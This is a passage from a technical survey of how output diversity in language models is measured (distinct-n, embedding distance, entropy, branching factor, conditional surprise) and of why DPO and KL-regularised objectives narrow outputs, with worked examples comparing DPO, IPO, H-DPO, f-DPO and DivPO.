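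The two larger sets have almost the same embedding distance, but one contains three times as many dishes as the other. Common answers dominate the average over pairs, while a count gives a dish that appears once the same weight as one that appears eleven times. The Vendi Score falls between the two. If DPO removed mainly rare answers, a count could therefore fall sharply while embedding distance barely changed.

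The number of samples also limits what a count can detect. In 16 samples, a model with 100 equally likely answers would produce about 14.9 distinct answers on average, and a model with 1,000 would produce about 15.9. A count from 16 samples can therefore reveal a collapse to a few answers, but it would barely change if the number of possible answers fell from 1,000 to 100.

Classifier errors also affect the count. Zhang and colleagues report that the classifier agreed with human labels on 79% of the test pairs, although an appendix gives 71%. If it misjudged 21% of comparisons at random, ten equivalent answers would form about 2.1 groups on average, and ten different answers only about 5.4. The model averages ranged from 1.76 to 6.74, so the classifier must be more accurate than that on clear cases. Such errors still tend to raise the count for repetitive models and lower it for varied ones,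 which shrinks the measured difference between them.

A bad answer can also start a new group. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, had the highest count, at 6.74. To account for quality, Zhang and colleagues added a second score, utility:

$$U = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, n_i\, u_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $n_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ starts a new group and 0 if it repeats an earlier one, and $u_i$ is the quality of answer $i$ on a scale from 1 to 10, based on a reward model. The weight $w_i$ is the chance that a user reads as far as answer $i$. The researchers assumed that a user asks for another answer 80% of the time, so $w_i = 0.8^{\,i-1}$ and later answers count for less. Llama 3.2 1B scored 2.81 on utility. Gemma 2 2B had fewer distinct answers (5.66) but the highest utility (4.63).

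### Agreement with human judgments

The standard test of diversity measures comes from Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*. They asked crowd workers to write five responses to a prompt, as different as possible in content. Each worker then chose one response and rephrased it five times, keeping its meaning. A good measure of content diversity should score the first set higher than the second.

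For each of three tasks, Tevet and Berant collected 100 sets of each kind. For each measure, they looked for the cutoff that best separated the two kinds. Other workers rated the variety of the sets from 1 to 5 as a human benchmark. Random guessing would classify 50% of the sets correctly.

| Measure | Story endings | Replies to Reddit comments | Completions of three-word prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
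| Distinct-n | 77% | 67% | 68% |
| Embedding similarity (Sentence-BERT) | 90% | 79% | 81% |
| Human ratings | 95% | 81% | 89% |

Embeddings did much better than phrase counts on all three tasks and came close to human ratings on two of them. However, phrase counts were better at detecting the temperature used to generate a set of model responses. For Reddit replies, distinct-n had a rank correlation of 0.89 with temperature, compared with 0.81 for human ratings. Tevet and Berant took this as a sign that temperature mostly changes a text's form, not its content.

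Human ratings are an imperfect standard. In pilot experiments, people gave low diversity scores to sets of responses that were varied but poorly written. To reduce this bias, Tevet and Berant had raters score the quality of one response first and then told them to ignore quality. People in the pilots also struggled to judge more than ten responses at once, while many DPO studies sample 16 answers per prompt.

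Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, reused this test and found a flaw in it. They used McDiv, the larger collection that Tevet and Berant released, to evaluate a new measure based on how predictable each answer is to a language model. On completions of three-word prompts, the new measure classified 84.6% of the sets correctly, compared with 89.7% for Sentence-BERT. They also noticed that many low-diversity sets were paraphrases of one unusually dramatic ending. Such endings are harder for language models to predict than ordinary ones, which can distort any measure that relies on predictability.

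Other recent work replaces human raters with models. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) uses ratings from a language model because human ratings are expensive and tend to confuse quality with variety. It cites earlier evidence of moderate agreement between human and model ratings. However, a measure may do well because it shares the model's biases. Khoriaty and colleagues raise this objection to NoveltyBench, where a high correlation with the classifier's labels could mean only that two models agree.

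The evidence therefore favours embeddings over phrase counts for measuring content, but mostly for short texts and large differences. Tevet and Berant's workers wrote single sentences, and the two kinds of set were meant to differ greatly. The stories in the Olmo 3 study averaged about 700 words, and DPO sometimes changed embedding distance by only a few hundredths. Success on Tevet and Berant's test does not show that a reader would notice such a change.

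### How wording and meaning diverged in Olmo 3

On story prompts, the base and final reasoning versions of Olmo 3 scored as follows:

| Measure | Base | Final reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| EAD | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| Embedding distance | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Vendi Score | 6.9 | 2.6 |
| NLI diversity | 1.16 | 1.12 |

Repetition within a single story lowers EAD but has little bearing on embedding distance, which compares whole stories, so the two can move in opposite directions. Two miniature sets of stories show how:

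- The sea rose, the sea rose. A king died, a king died. Two dogs barked, two dogs barked. Snow fell quietly, snow fell quietly.
- A sailor comes home. The mariner returns. Some seaman sails back. An old seafarer reaches port.

The first set tells four different stories but has only 12 distinct words out of 24, so its distinct-1 is 0.5. The second set tells one story four times without repeating a word, so its distinct-1 is 1. If similarity is 1 for two outputs that tell the same story and 0 for two that don't, the first set has a distance of 1 and the second a distance of 0. A model that moved from the first pattern to the second would therefore become more varied in wording but less varied in meaning.

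Karouzos and colleagues emphasize the second pattern, but the first probably matters too, because base models tend to repeat themselves. Peeperkorn and colleagues used human-written openings to try to limit such repetition, and measured variety in wording by comparing n-gram counts between stories. By this measure, wording became less varied after instruction tuning in all five models they tested. They did not test Olmo 3, and that alone may explain why their results differ. Still, their results suggest that much of the rise in EAD came from less repetition within each story, not from greater differences in wording between stories.

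Repetition in the base model cannot explain the later change between the SFT and DPO checkpoints of the reasoning version, however. EAD on story prompts rose from 0.73 to 0.83 while embedding distance fell from 0.24 to 0.21. SFT had already made the stories much better by then, with a judge preferring them to the base model's in 97% of comparisons. Rewording more plausibly explains this smaller divergence. Calculating EAD separately for each story would test this explanation. If the score within stories stayed the same while the pooled score rose, the added variety in wording would have to be between stories.

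## Entropy and surprise computed from token probabilities

Phrase counts and embedding distances compare finished answers, so they can detect only the variety that appears in a sample. At each step, however, a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next, and researchers with access to those probabilities can measure how widely the model spreads them.

### Entropy of whole answers

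The entropy of a model's answers to a prompt $x$ is

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Entropy is zero when the model always gives the same answer and $\log n$ when it gives each of $n$ answers with equal probability, so the exponential of the entropy is an effective number of answers. Entropy is measured in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms.

The sum runs over every possible answer, so researchers estimate it by sampling $M$ answers and averaging their negative log-probabilities:

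$$\hat{H} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log \pi(y^{(i)} \mid x)$$

The entropy estimate is correct on average but often too low in a small sample. Suppose a model gives one answer 99% of the time and spreads the other 1% evenly over a million answers. The entropy is 0.19 nats, nearly all of it from the rare answers. A sample of 50 answers has a 61% chance of including none of the rare ones, in which case the estimate is only 0.01 nats.

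Entropy is also one of the two parts of KL divergence. Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, use this decomposition:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - H(\pi)$$

The first term, the cross-entropy, is the average negative log-probability that the reference model assigns to the trained model's answers. In the earlier example of two trained models with almost equal KL divergences, the one that repeats a common answer has a cross-entropy of 2.4 and an entropy of 0. The one that gives ten rare answers equally often has a cross-entropy of 4.6 and an entropy of 2.3.

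Omura and colleagues trained several versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a modified DPO loss that gives the entropy term its own weight. At temperature 1, raising the weight from 0.8 to 1.2 increased entropy from 0.98 to 1.72. Self-BLEU fell from 0.39 to 0.25 and distinct-1 rose from 0.27 to 0.31, so all three measures showed more variety. However, all three depend on wording, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the outputs also varied more in meaning.

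### Many wordings of one answer

A model writes one token at a time, so the entropy of its answers is the expected sum of its next-token entropies along the way. The next-token entropy after a prefix $y_{<t}$ (the text written so far) is

$$h_t = -\sum_v p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Token entropy is the average of $h_t$ over positions.

Suppose two models suggest dinner in four words, each of them one token. The first starts with "Maybe" or "Perhaps", continues with "make" or "cook", then "some" or "a", and always ends with "soup". Each of the first three choices is even, so the answer entropy is 3 bits and the token entropy is 0.75 bits. The second model always writes "Maybe make some" and then chooses evenly among soup, curry, pasta and salad. Its answer entropy is 2 bits and its token entropy 0.5 bits. The first model has the higher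 entropy but only one dish to offer. If each wording has a single meaning, the total splits into two parts:

$$H(\text{answer}) = H(\text{meaning}) + H(\text{wording} \mid \text{meaning})$$

Token probabilities give only the total entropy, which is 3 bits for the first model, all from differences in wording, and 2 bits for the second, all from differences in meaning.

To measure diversity in meaning alone, researchers can group or label the sampled answers and calculate the entropy of the labels. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) uses a language model to label each story with one word for each of eight attributes, including its location, genre and main character's name, then averages the eight entropies to get a score. Instruction-tuned models scored much lower than base models. Differences outside the eight attributes do not affect the score.

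For short answers, removing differences of case, punctuation and articles may be enough to group equivalent ones. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) applies this method to 200 answers per survey question. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was asked to name the most important problem, its answers had an entropy of 1.26 nats, equivalent to 3.5 equally likely answers. The entropy rose to 2.92 nats, or 18.5 answers, when each request used one of ten paraphrases chosen at random. Across four models and five questions, paraphrasing added 0.98 nats on average, while changes in spacing and punctuation added 0.01. Some of the gain from paraphrasing is diversity across prompts, since a model with one fixed answer to each of ten paraphrases could reach 2.3 nats.

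Training also affects how well token entropy reflects diversity of meaning. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) reports that fine-tuning nearly tripled the correlation between entropy per token and diversity of meaning, after controlling for model family, task, prompt and length. A fall in token entropy from a base model to a fine-tuned one may therefore exaggerate the loss of diversity in meaning. The comparison does not isolate DPO, so it does not show whether the correlation also changes between the SFT and DPO checkpoints.

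### Branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, convert entropy into an effective number of continuations per token, the branching factor:

$$B = \exp\left(\frac{H(\pi)}{N}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the length of the answer in tokens. A model that always split its probability evenly between two tokens would have a branching factor of 2, and a fully predictable one would have a factor of 1.

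One study sampled 50 answers per prompt at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. For short answers, it summed the exact next-token entropies, which include tokens the sampler could have drawn but did not. For long answers, it used the negative log-probability of the sampled text, because the per-token averages of the two measures converge as an answer gets longer. It then divided each total by the answer's length, averaged the results across answers and took the exponential.

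Models aligned through instruction tuning or preference training usually had a branching factor two to five times lower than their base models. The gap was widest at the start of an answer, where the branching factor could fall by a factor of ten, such as from 12 to 1.2. In another experiment, a small aligned model supplied single words to a large base model wherever the base model was uncertain, and the base model's branching factor dropped quickly. Yang and colleagues think this supports their hypothesis that alignment steers a model towards stock phrases such as "Sure", after which even the base model has few likely continuations.

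The top-p cutoff affects these figures. In the earlier example of story settings, where DPO raised the sea's share from 60% to 90%, the effective number of settings falls from 2.5 to 1.5 without a cutoff. With top-p at 0.9, it falls from 1.9 to 1.0, because after DPO the sampler removes every setting except the sea.

Averaging over tokens can also hide an important loss. Suppose a model chooses one of 16 plots with equal probability and then writes a 500-token story. If training removes all but one plot and leaves the variety of wording unchanged, the entropy of the story falls by 4 bits. Averaged over the 500 tokens, this drop lowers the branching factor by only 0.6%.

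The branching factor usually declines as an answer continues, so a model can score lower just by writing longer answers. When Yang and colleagues compared reasoning models with models that answer directly, they cut the outputs to the same length at each point of comparison. The reasoning models still had lower branching factors, even at the earliest positions.

Researchers must also decide how to average entropy across answers of different lengths. Suppose half of a model's answers have 10 tokens with 1 nat of entropy per token, and half have 90 tokens with 0.2 nats per token. Averaging over answers gives 0.6 nats, or a branching factor of 1.8. Averaging over all tokens gives 0.28 nats, or a branching factor of 1.3. Cheng and colleagues find the average over answers better suited to stories and the average over tokens better suited to mathematics and code.

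### Top-k entropy and top-k mass

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, wanted a measure cheap enough to monitor throughout training. Instead of sampling many answers per prompt, they calculated the entropy of the ten most probable next tokens:

$$H_{10} = -\sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

They used this top-k entropy as a proxy for per-prompt diversity and combined it with the top-k mass, $M_{10} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i$, the total probability of the same ten tokens.

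The entropy of the ten most likely tokens and their total probability are both needed because probability can shift to thousands of unlikely tokens while the top ten stay evenly spread. Shi and colleagues saw this in runs with a hinge loss based on SLiC, where entropy kept rising as the top ten's total probability fell. They warn that this shift makes outputs more random and can cause a model to switch languages partway through a text. If entropy were measured over the whole vocabulary, the shift would look like greater variety.

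The definition leaves one detail unclear. Shi and colleagues call $p_k$ the probability distribution over the top $k$ tokens, which suggests that they rescale the ten probabilities to sum to 1, but the formula includes no such step. The choice can change the result:

| Probabilities of the top ten tokens | Top-k mass | Entropy with rescaling | Entropy without rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ten at 9.9% | 99% | 3.32 bits | 3.30 bits |
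| ten at 6% | 60% | 3.32 bits | 2.44 bits |
| one at 90%, nine at 1% | 99% | 0.73 bits | 0.73 bits |
| one at 63%, nine at 0.7% | 69% | 0.73 bits | 0.87 bits |

Rescaling the ten tokens' probabilities to sum to 1 makes their entropy depend only on how evenly they share probability. Their total probability before rescaling separately measures any loss to other tokens. Without rescaling, such a loss lowers the entropy of an even distribution but raises the entropy of a peaked one, so a change in entropy is harder to interpret.

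The scale is also inconsistent. The formula has a maximum of $\log_2 10$, or about 3.32 bits, with or without rescaling, but a footnote gives the maximum as 1. Dividing by $\log_2 10$ would reconcile the two. The choice of scale does not affect the direction of a trend, but anyone who sets a threshold for stopping training needs to know which scale the threshold uses.

### Progressive conditional surprise

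The measure that Khoriaty and colleagues tested on McDiv takes its probabilities from a separate scoring model. If answers resemble one another, a model that has read some of them should find the next one easier to predict. The calculation has four steps:

1. Put the prompt and its $n$ answers, in random order, into one text for a base model $\theta$ to read.
2. Calculate the surprise of each answer $r_k$, given the prompt $p$ and the answers before it, in bits per byte:

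$$a_k = \frac{-\log_2 \theta(r_k \mid r_1, \dots, r_{k-1}, p)}{\lVert r_k \rVert}$$

3. Repeat with other random orders and average the surprise at each position.
4. Multiply the surprise at the last position by a coherence term $C$:

$$D = C \times a_n \qquad\qquad C = 2^{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i}$$

Here $\lVert r_k \rVert$ is the length of answer $k$ in bytes, and $h_i$ is the surprise per byte of answer $i$ when the scoring model is given only the prompt. The coherence term lowers the score of gibberish, whose surprise per byte stays high however much of it the model is given.

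Khoriaty and colleagues checked the score on artificial sets of ten texts, using Qwen2.5-3B as the scoring model:

| Set | Final surprise $a_n$ | Coherence $C$ | Score $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| random characters | 6.68 | 0.007 | 0.05 |
| paraphrases of one text | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| coherent texts of several kinds | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| scrambled texts of several kinds | 1.40 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
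| coherent and incoherent texts mixed | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.41 |

The score correctly ranked varied coherent texts above paraphrases and random characters, but the scrambled and mixed sets scored higher still, contrary to the researchers' predictions. With GPT-2 as the scoring model, the coherent set scored higher than the scrambled one, so the ranking can depend on the scoring model. Khoriaty and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve from $a_1$ to $a_n$ as well as the score.

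Another weakness of the formula is that training could lower the score by making each answer more predictable, without making the answers any more alike. If answers have nothing in common, reading the others does not help predict any one of them, so $a_n$ equals the surprise of a single answer, $h$, and the score is $h \times 2^{-h}$. If training reduced $h$ from 1.0 to 0.7 bits per byte, the score would fall by 14%, from 0.50 to 0.43.

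Answer length also affects the score, because later parts of a long answer are easier to predict from the earlier parts. Khoriaty and colleagues collected ten answers to each prompt from each of four OLMo 2 checkpoints. They cut all 40 answers to the length of the shortest and dropped any prompt where that length was under 50 bytes. This removed 111 of 300 prompts, including many with naturally short answers. The score fell at each stage of post-training, both in this analysis and when they repeated it on all 300 prompts without cutting the answers.

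### Cost, access and the choice of prefixes

| Measure | Text needed | Probabilities needed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer entropy | sampled answers | the tested model's, for the sampled tokens |
| Token entropy | prefixes, from samples or stored text | the tested model's, for the whole vocabulary |
| Top-k entropy and mass | prefixes, from samples or stored text | the tested model's, for the ten likeliest tokens |
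| Progressive conditional surprise | several answers per prompt | the scoring model's only |

Exact token entropy requires a sum over the vocabulary at every position, while the log-probability of a sampled answer requires one number per token. Top-k entropy takes the least compute to monitor because it does not require repeated answers. Progressive conditional surprise takes more compute. Scoring ten answers in 50 random orders takes 60 runs of the scoring model, 50 of which process all ten answers at once. But it works for human writing and for models whose developers do not release token probabilities. Measuring surprise per byte also makes it less dependent on how a model divides text into tokens, whereas branching factors are hard to compare between model families with different vocabularies.

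Every token-level measure depends on the prefixes used to compute it. Yang and colleagues showed this by replacing the start of a model's text with random tokens. In both base and aligned models, the branching factor rose sharply, then fell again as the model continued. Random tokens are an extreme case, but the same problem can arise with stored preference data. A model that always suggests soup may be quite uncertain about how to continue a stored answer about curry, so its token entropy there would be high even though no user would see that variety.

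Shi and colleagues define top-k entropy for "the model's next token distribution" but do not specify the prefix. Computing entropy on the same stored prefixes for the SFT and DPO checkpoints shows how DPO changed the model's predictions for identical text. Using prefixes that each checkpoint generates comes closer to measuring the variety users experience, but differences between the prefixes may then account for part of any difference in entropy.

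## Why the DPO loss can narrow outputs

The DPO training method can reduce output diversity for two reasons. First, the objective it shares with RLHF often has a solution that is narrower than the reference model. Second, DPO trains on a limited set of answer pairs, and its loss does not determine the probabilities of answers outside that set. Researchers have tested these explanations by changing the penalty in the loss or the choice of pairs.

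### The exact optimum

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.8. Multiplying each probability by exp(reward/beta) and rescaling gives the ideal trained model:

| Model | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Effective number of answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 0.90 |
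| Optimum, beta = 1 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 2.7 | 0.91 |
| Optimum, beta = 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 1.6 | 0.98 |

The effective number is the exponential of the entropy. At the lower beta, A takes most of the probability although its reward is only slightly higher. The odds between two answers show why:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \exp\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta}\right)$$

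A reward gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds by 1.2 when beta is 1 and by 7.4 when beta is 0.1. B and C have equal rewards, so their odds stay at 3 to 2 for any beta. The optimum therefore exaggerates differences in reward and never evens out the probabilities of equally good answers that the reference model produces at different rates.

With a small beta, DPO can turn a modest majority among annotators into near-unanimity in the model. If 60% of annotators prefer one answer to another, the Bradley–Terry reward gap is log 1.5, or about 0.41. If the two answers start out equally likely, the optimal model at beta = 1 reproduces the 60/40 split. At beta = 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, and the majority's answer appears 98% of the time. In 2024, Xiao and colleagues called the extreme form of this effect "preference collapse".

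Annotators may also favour text because it is familiar. *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026) cites earlier work that attributes part of the narrowing to this typicality bias. If the reward includes a small bonus of 0.1 times the log of the reference probability, then at beta = 0.1 the optimum squares the reference probabilities before rescaling. Three equally good answers with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would move to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11.

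The KL penalty sets no useful lower limit on an answer's probability, although some theorists describe it as a guarantee against collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves only that the optimum gives every answer a probability above zero if the reference model does. With beta at 0.01, B and C would together appear about twice in a billion samples, so a measure based on 16 or 50 answers would almost certainly miss them.

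### Why ideal RLHF would narrow as much

Nothing in this example depends on DPO. Write $J(\pi)$ for the shared objective, the average reward minus beta times the KL divergence from the reference model. The appendix of *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives an exact identity:

$$\beta \log Z - J(\pi) = \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The left side is how far a model falls short of the best possible score, and the right side is zero only when the model equals $\pi^*$. Any algorithm that fully maximizes the objective must therefore end at $\pi^*$. With the same rewards and beta, ideal RLHF would also give answer A 88% probability.

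GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that collapse is a natural consequence of optimizing the objective correctly, whichever optimization algorithm a developer uses. Their argument covers common settings such as weak regularization. This qualification matters because at beta = 1 the optimum is almost as varied as the reference, as shown in the table.

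*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure toward narrow outputs to the maximization of average reward, not to the KL penalty, which opposes that pressure. Without the penalty, the best model in the example would always give answer A. If all three rewards were equal, a model that always gave one answer would score as well as one that gave all three. Raising beta restrains this pressure but also gives up most of the improvement in average reward, which is only 0.01 at beta = 1.

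If DPO and RLHF narrow outputs by different amounts in practice, the difference must come from how closely each method approaches the optimum, or from the rewards and data that determine that optimum. DPO has three weaknesses in these areas.

### Unanimous labels and unlimited margins

The DPO loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$, where the margin $m$ is the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. If 90% of annotators prefer the first answer, the average loss is lowest at $m = \log 9$, or about 2.2. At 99%, the best margin is 4.6. If every label agrees, the loss keeps falling however large the margin gets. Changing beta affects how fast the margin grows but does not limit it, so the odds of the rejected answer against the preferred one would fall towards zero.

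Preference data can easily look unanimous, because a single label per pair has the same effect on the DPO loss as unanimous agreement. If annotators would split 60/40 on a pair but only one of them labels it, the data shows a 100/0 preference.

Azar and colleagues made this argument in 2023 and proposed IPO as a remedy. In the notation of Rafailov and colleagues, IPO replaces $-\log \sigma(m)$ with $(m-1)^2$, which is lowest at a margin of exactly 1. Beta therefore again limits how far the odds rise, even when the labels are unanimous. The odds rise by a factor of about 22,000 at beta = 0.1 and by a factor of 2.7 at beta = 1.

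In their 2024 experiments on summaries, Rafailov and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with seven values of beta. IPO generally ended closer to the reference model than DPO did at the same beta, as the argument predicts, and the largest IPO model showed little or no overoptimization. But the final KL divergence of the DPO models clearly depended on beta, so the penalty still had an effect. Training ends long before a margin becomes infinite, and a pair's weight in the gradient falls from 0.5 at the start to less than 0.01 at a margin of 5. The experiments support the argument about drift, but they did not measure diversity and so do not show how drift affects it.

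When the labels always favor the same response in a pair, the reward model in RLHF, like DPO, is trained to keep widening the reward gap between the two responses. However, RLHF then applies the KL penalty to the finite rewards the model has learned, whereas DPO has no separate step that could limit the effect on the policy.

### Falling probability for both answers

The DPO loss depends on the odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one, so it can fall while both become less likely. Suppose each answer starts at 30%, and the preferred one drops to 10% and the rejected one to 1%. The odds rise from 1 to 10, so the loss falls, while the total probability of all other answers grows from 40% to 89%. Razin and colleagues studied such cases in 2025 under the name likelihood displacement.

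The effect on diversity depends on where the probability goes. If one unseen answer receives all 89%, the effective number of answers is 1.5. If 89 unseen answers receive 1% each, the effective number is 79. In the hinge-loss runs of Shi and colleagues, probability spread to thousands of unlikely tokens, as in the second case. Displacement can therefore explain a loss of diversity only when the probability concentrates on a few answers.

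Rafailov and colleagues also reproduced the effect in a small experiment. They built an artificial language as a tree with three choices at every step, and their entire dataset was one preference between two paths. After SFT on the preferred path, they trained a small recurrent network with DPO, IPO or SLiC. Both paths became less likely, and paths outside the data gained substantial probability. This happened even with IPO, which limits the margin, so such a limit does not prevent displacement.

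A falling probability for preferred answers is not by itself a sign of failure. Developers usually train the reference model on the preferred answers first, so these resemble samples from the reference model. Their average implicit reward, divided by beta, is then roughly

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}\right] \approx -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

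which is negative as soon as the model changes at all. Even the move from the reference to the exact optimum at beta = 0.1 in the three-answer example lowers this average by 0.43 nats, although answer A gains probability. In the summary experiments, win rates first rose as the preferred answers became less likely, and declined only later. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that some fall in likelihood may be necessary for improvement.

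### Answers outside the pairs

Displacement is possible because the loss does not determine the rest of the distribution. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that has three possible answers, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$. The dataset contains two conflicting labels, one preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ and the other preferring $y_2$ to $y_1$. If the reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ the same probability, the loss is

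$$-\log \sigma(m) - \log \sigma(-m)$$

and it is lowest at $m = 0$, where the trained model also gives them the same probability. The distribution (0.5, 0.5, 0) meets this condition, and so does (0, 0, 1), if one treats the zeros as extremely small probabilities. The first model alternates between two answers, while the second always gives an answer that no annotator has compared with anything. Their diversity is opposite and their loss identical.

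The conflicting labels give the loss a finite minimum. With a single label, the probabilities can also vary without changing the loss. For example, (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) and (0.10, 0.01, 0.89) have equal loss because both make $y_1$ ten times as likely as $y_2$. More pairs remove only some of this freedom.

RLHF constrains the output distribution more tightly than DPO. Its KL penalty depends on the probability of every answer, including $y_3$, and its objective has only one maximum for a given reward function. If the three answers had equal rewards, that maximum would be the reference model. But the reward of $y_3$ must be estimated from other examples, and at beta = 0.1 an error of 0.2 would multiply the odds of $y_3$ by 7.4. With RLHF, the uncertainty therefore comes from the reward model, and the KL penalty limits its effect on the outputs.

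The three-answer example shows the range of solutions the loss permits, but training is likely to produce a much smaller range. DPO starts from the reference model and takes a limited number of steps, and which of the equally good solutions it approaches depends on how the network generalizes. The mathematics does not make the narrow solutions more likely.

### Changing the penalty

If the shared objective causes the narrowing, a change to its penalty should change diversity in a predictable way. H-DPO, the modified loss of Omura and colleagues, splits the KL divergence into its two parts and multiplies the entropy part by a new setting, alpha:

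$$J = \mathbb{E}[r] + \alpha\beta H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The optimum and the loss become

$$\pi^* \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1/\alpha} \exp\left(\frac{r}{\alpha\beta}\right) \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\alpha\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

Alpha = 1 is ordinary DPO. Soft Preference Learning, which Slocum and colleagues proposed in 2025, also gives entropy and cross-entropy separate weights.

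Another approach, f-DPO, replaces the divergence. Ordinary DPO uses the reverse KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which only lightly penalizes dropping some of the reference model's answers, while the forward KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \| \pi)$, penalizes this heavily. For a general penalty $\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, f\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$, the loss uses $\beta f'(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ wherever DPO uses $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. With forward KL, this term is $-\beta\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta$.

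Applied to the example with rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.8, the variants have these optima:

| Penalty, all at beta = 0.1 | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO (reverse KL) | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 1.6 |
| H-DPO, alpha = 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 1.8 |
| H-DPO, alpha = 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1.3 |
| Forward KL | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 1.9 |

Omura and colleagues found the predicted order. At temperature 1, ordinary DPO had an entropy of 1.32 and a distinct-2 of 0.63, both between the values for alpha = 0.8 and alpha = 1.2. The penalty therefore controls variety, at least in wording, which supports the shared objective as a cause. However, H-DPO directly adjusts entropy, one of these two measures.

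The advantage of a high alpha also reversed when Omura and colleagues varied the temperature. Among settings with equal accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, models with a lower alpha had higher entropy because raising the temperature reduced their accuracy less. The reversal may occur because the optimum for a given alpha equals the DPO optimum raised to the power $1/\alpha$, which is what sampling whole answers at temperature alpha would produce. Changing alpha thus resembles changing the temperature, so comparing models at one fixed temperature cannot show which offers more variety at a given quality.

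The best alpha also depended on the task. On GSM8K math problems, alpha = 0.8 did better than ordinary DPO when the model had many attempts at each problem. On HumanEval programming problems, alpha = 1.1 did better once the model had more than 100 attempts. Omura and colleagues attribute the difference to the many valid programs that can solve one coding problem.

The f-DPO experiments (Wang and colleagues, 2023) suggest that the direction of the KL divergence affects output diversity. According to *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), reverse KL gave the best accuracy but the worst diversity in these experiments, while forward KL gave the best diversity but lower accuracy. Omura and colleagues object that such comparisons ignored temperature, and that changing it could have produced a similar trade-off without retraining.

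GX-Chen and colleagues dispute the importance of direction. They argue that with weak regularization, or with equal rewards for all correct answers, both divergences tend to define a concentrated target. The example partly supports this. At beta = 0.01, answer A gets practically 100% of the probability under reverse KL and 98% under forward KL, so both targets are narrow. But forward KL leaves B and C more than 2% between them, compared with about two parts in a billion under reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues rescale the rewards so that the target covers all the high-reward answers. They report that this improved diversity in language models and chemical models with either divergence, while either divergence alone failed. This supports their claim that the target matters more than the direction, although their experiments used reinforcement learning, not DPO.

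### Changing the pairs

DivPO, the method of Lanchantin and colleagues, keeps the ordinary DPO loss and changes only the selection of answers:

1. Sample a pool of answers to each prompt and score them with a reward model.
2. Form a high-reward group from the answers within a fraction $\rho$ of the score range from the top, and a low-reward group in the same way from the bottom.
3. Use the most unusual answer in the high group as the preferred one, and the least unusual answer in the low group as the rejected one.

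An answer counts as unusual if the model gives it a low probability, if its words are rare in the group, or if another language model rates it as unusual. At $\rho = 0$, the method reduces to the common practice of pairing the best answer with the worst.

One of their experiments separates the effect of the exact optimum from the other causes of narrowing. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for a random persona with a first name, a city and an occupation. The reward was 1 for correctly formatted output and 0 for anything else, so every valid persona had the same reward. The exact optimum would therefore preserve the relative frequencies of valid personas from the reference model.

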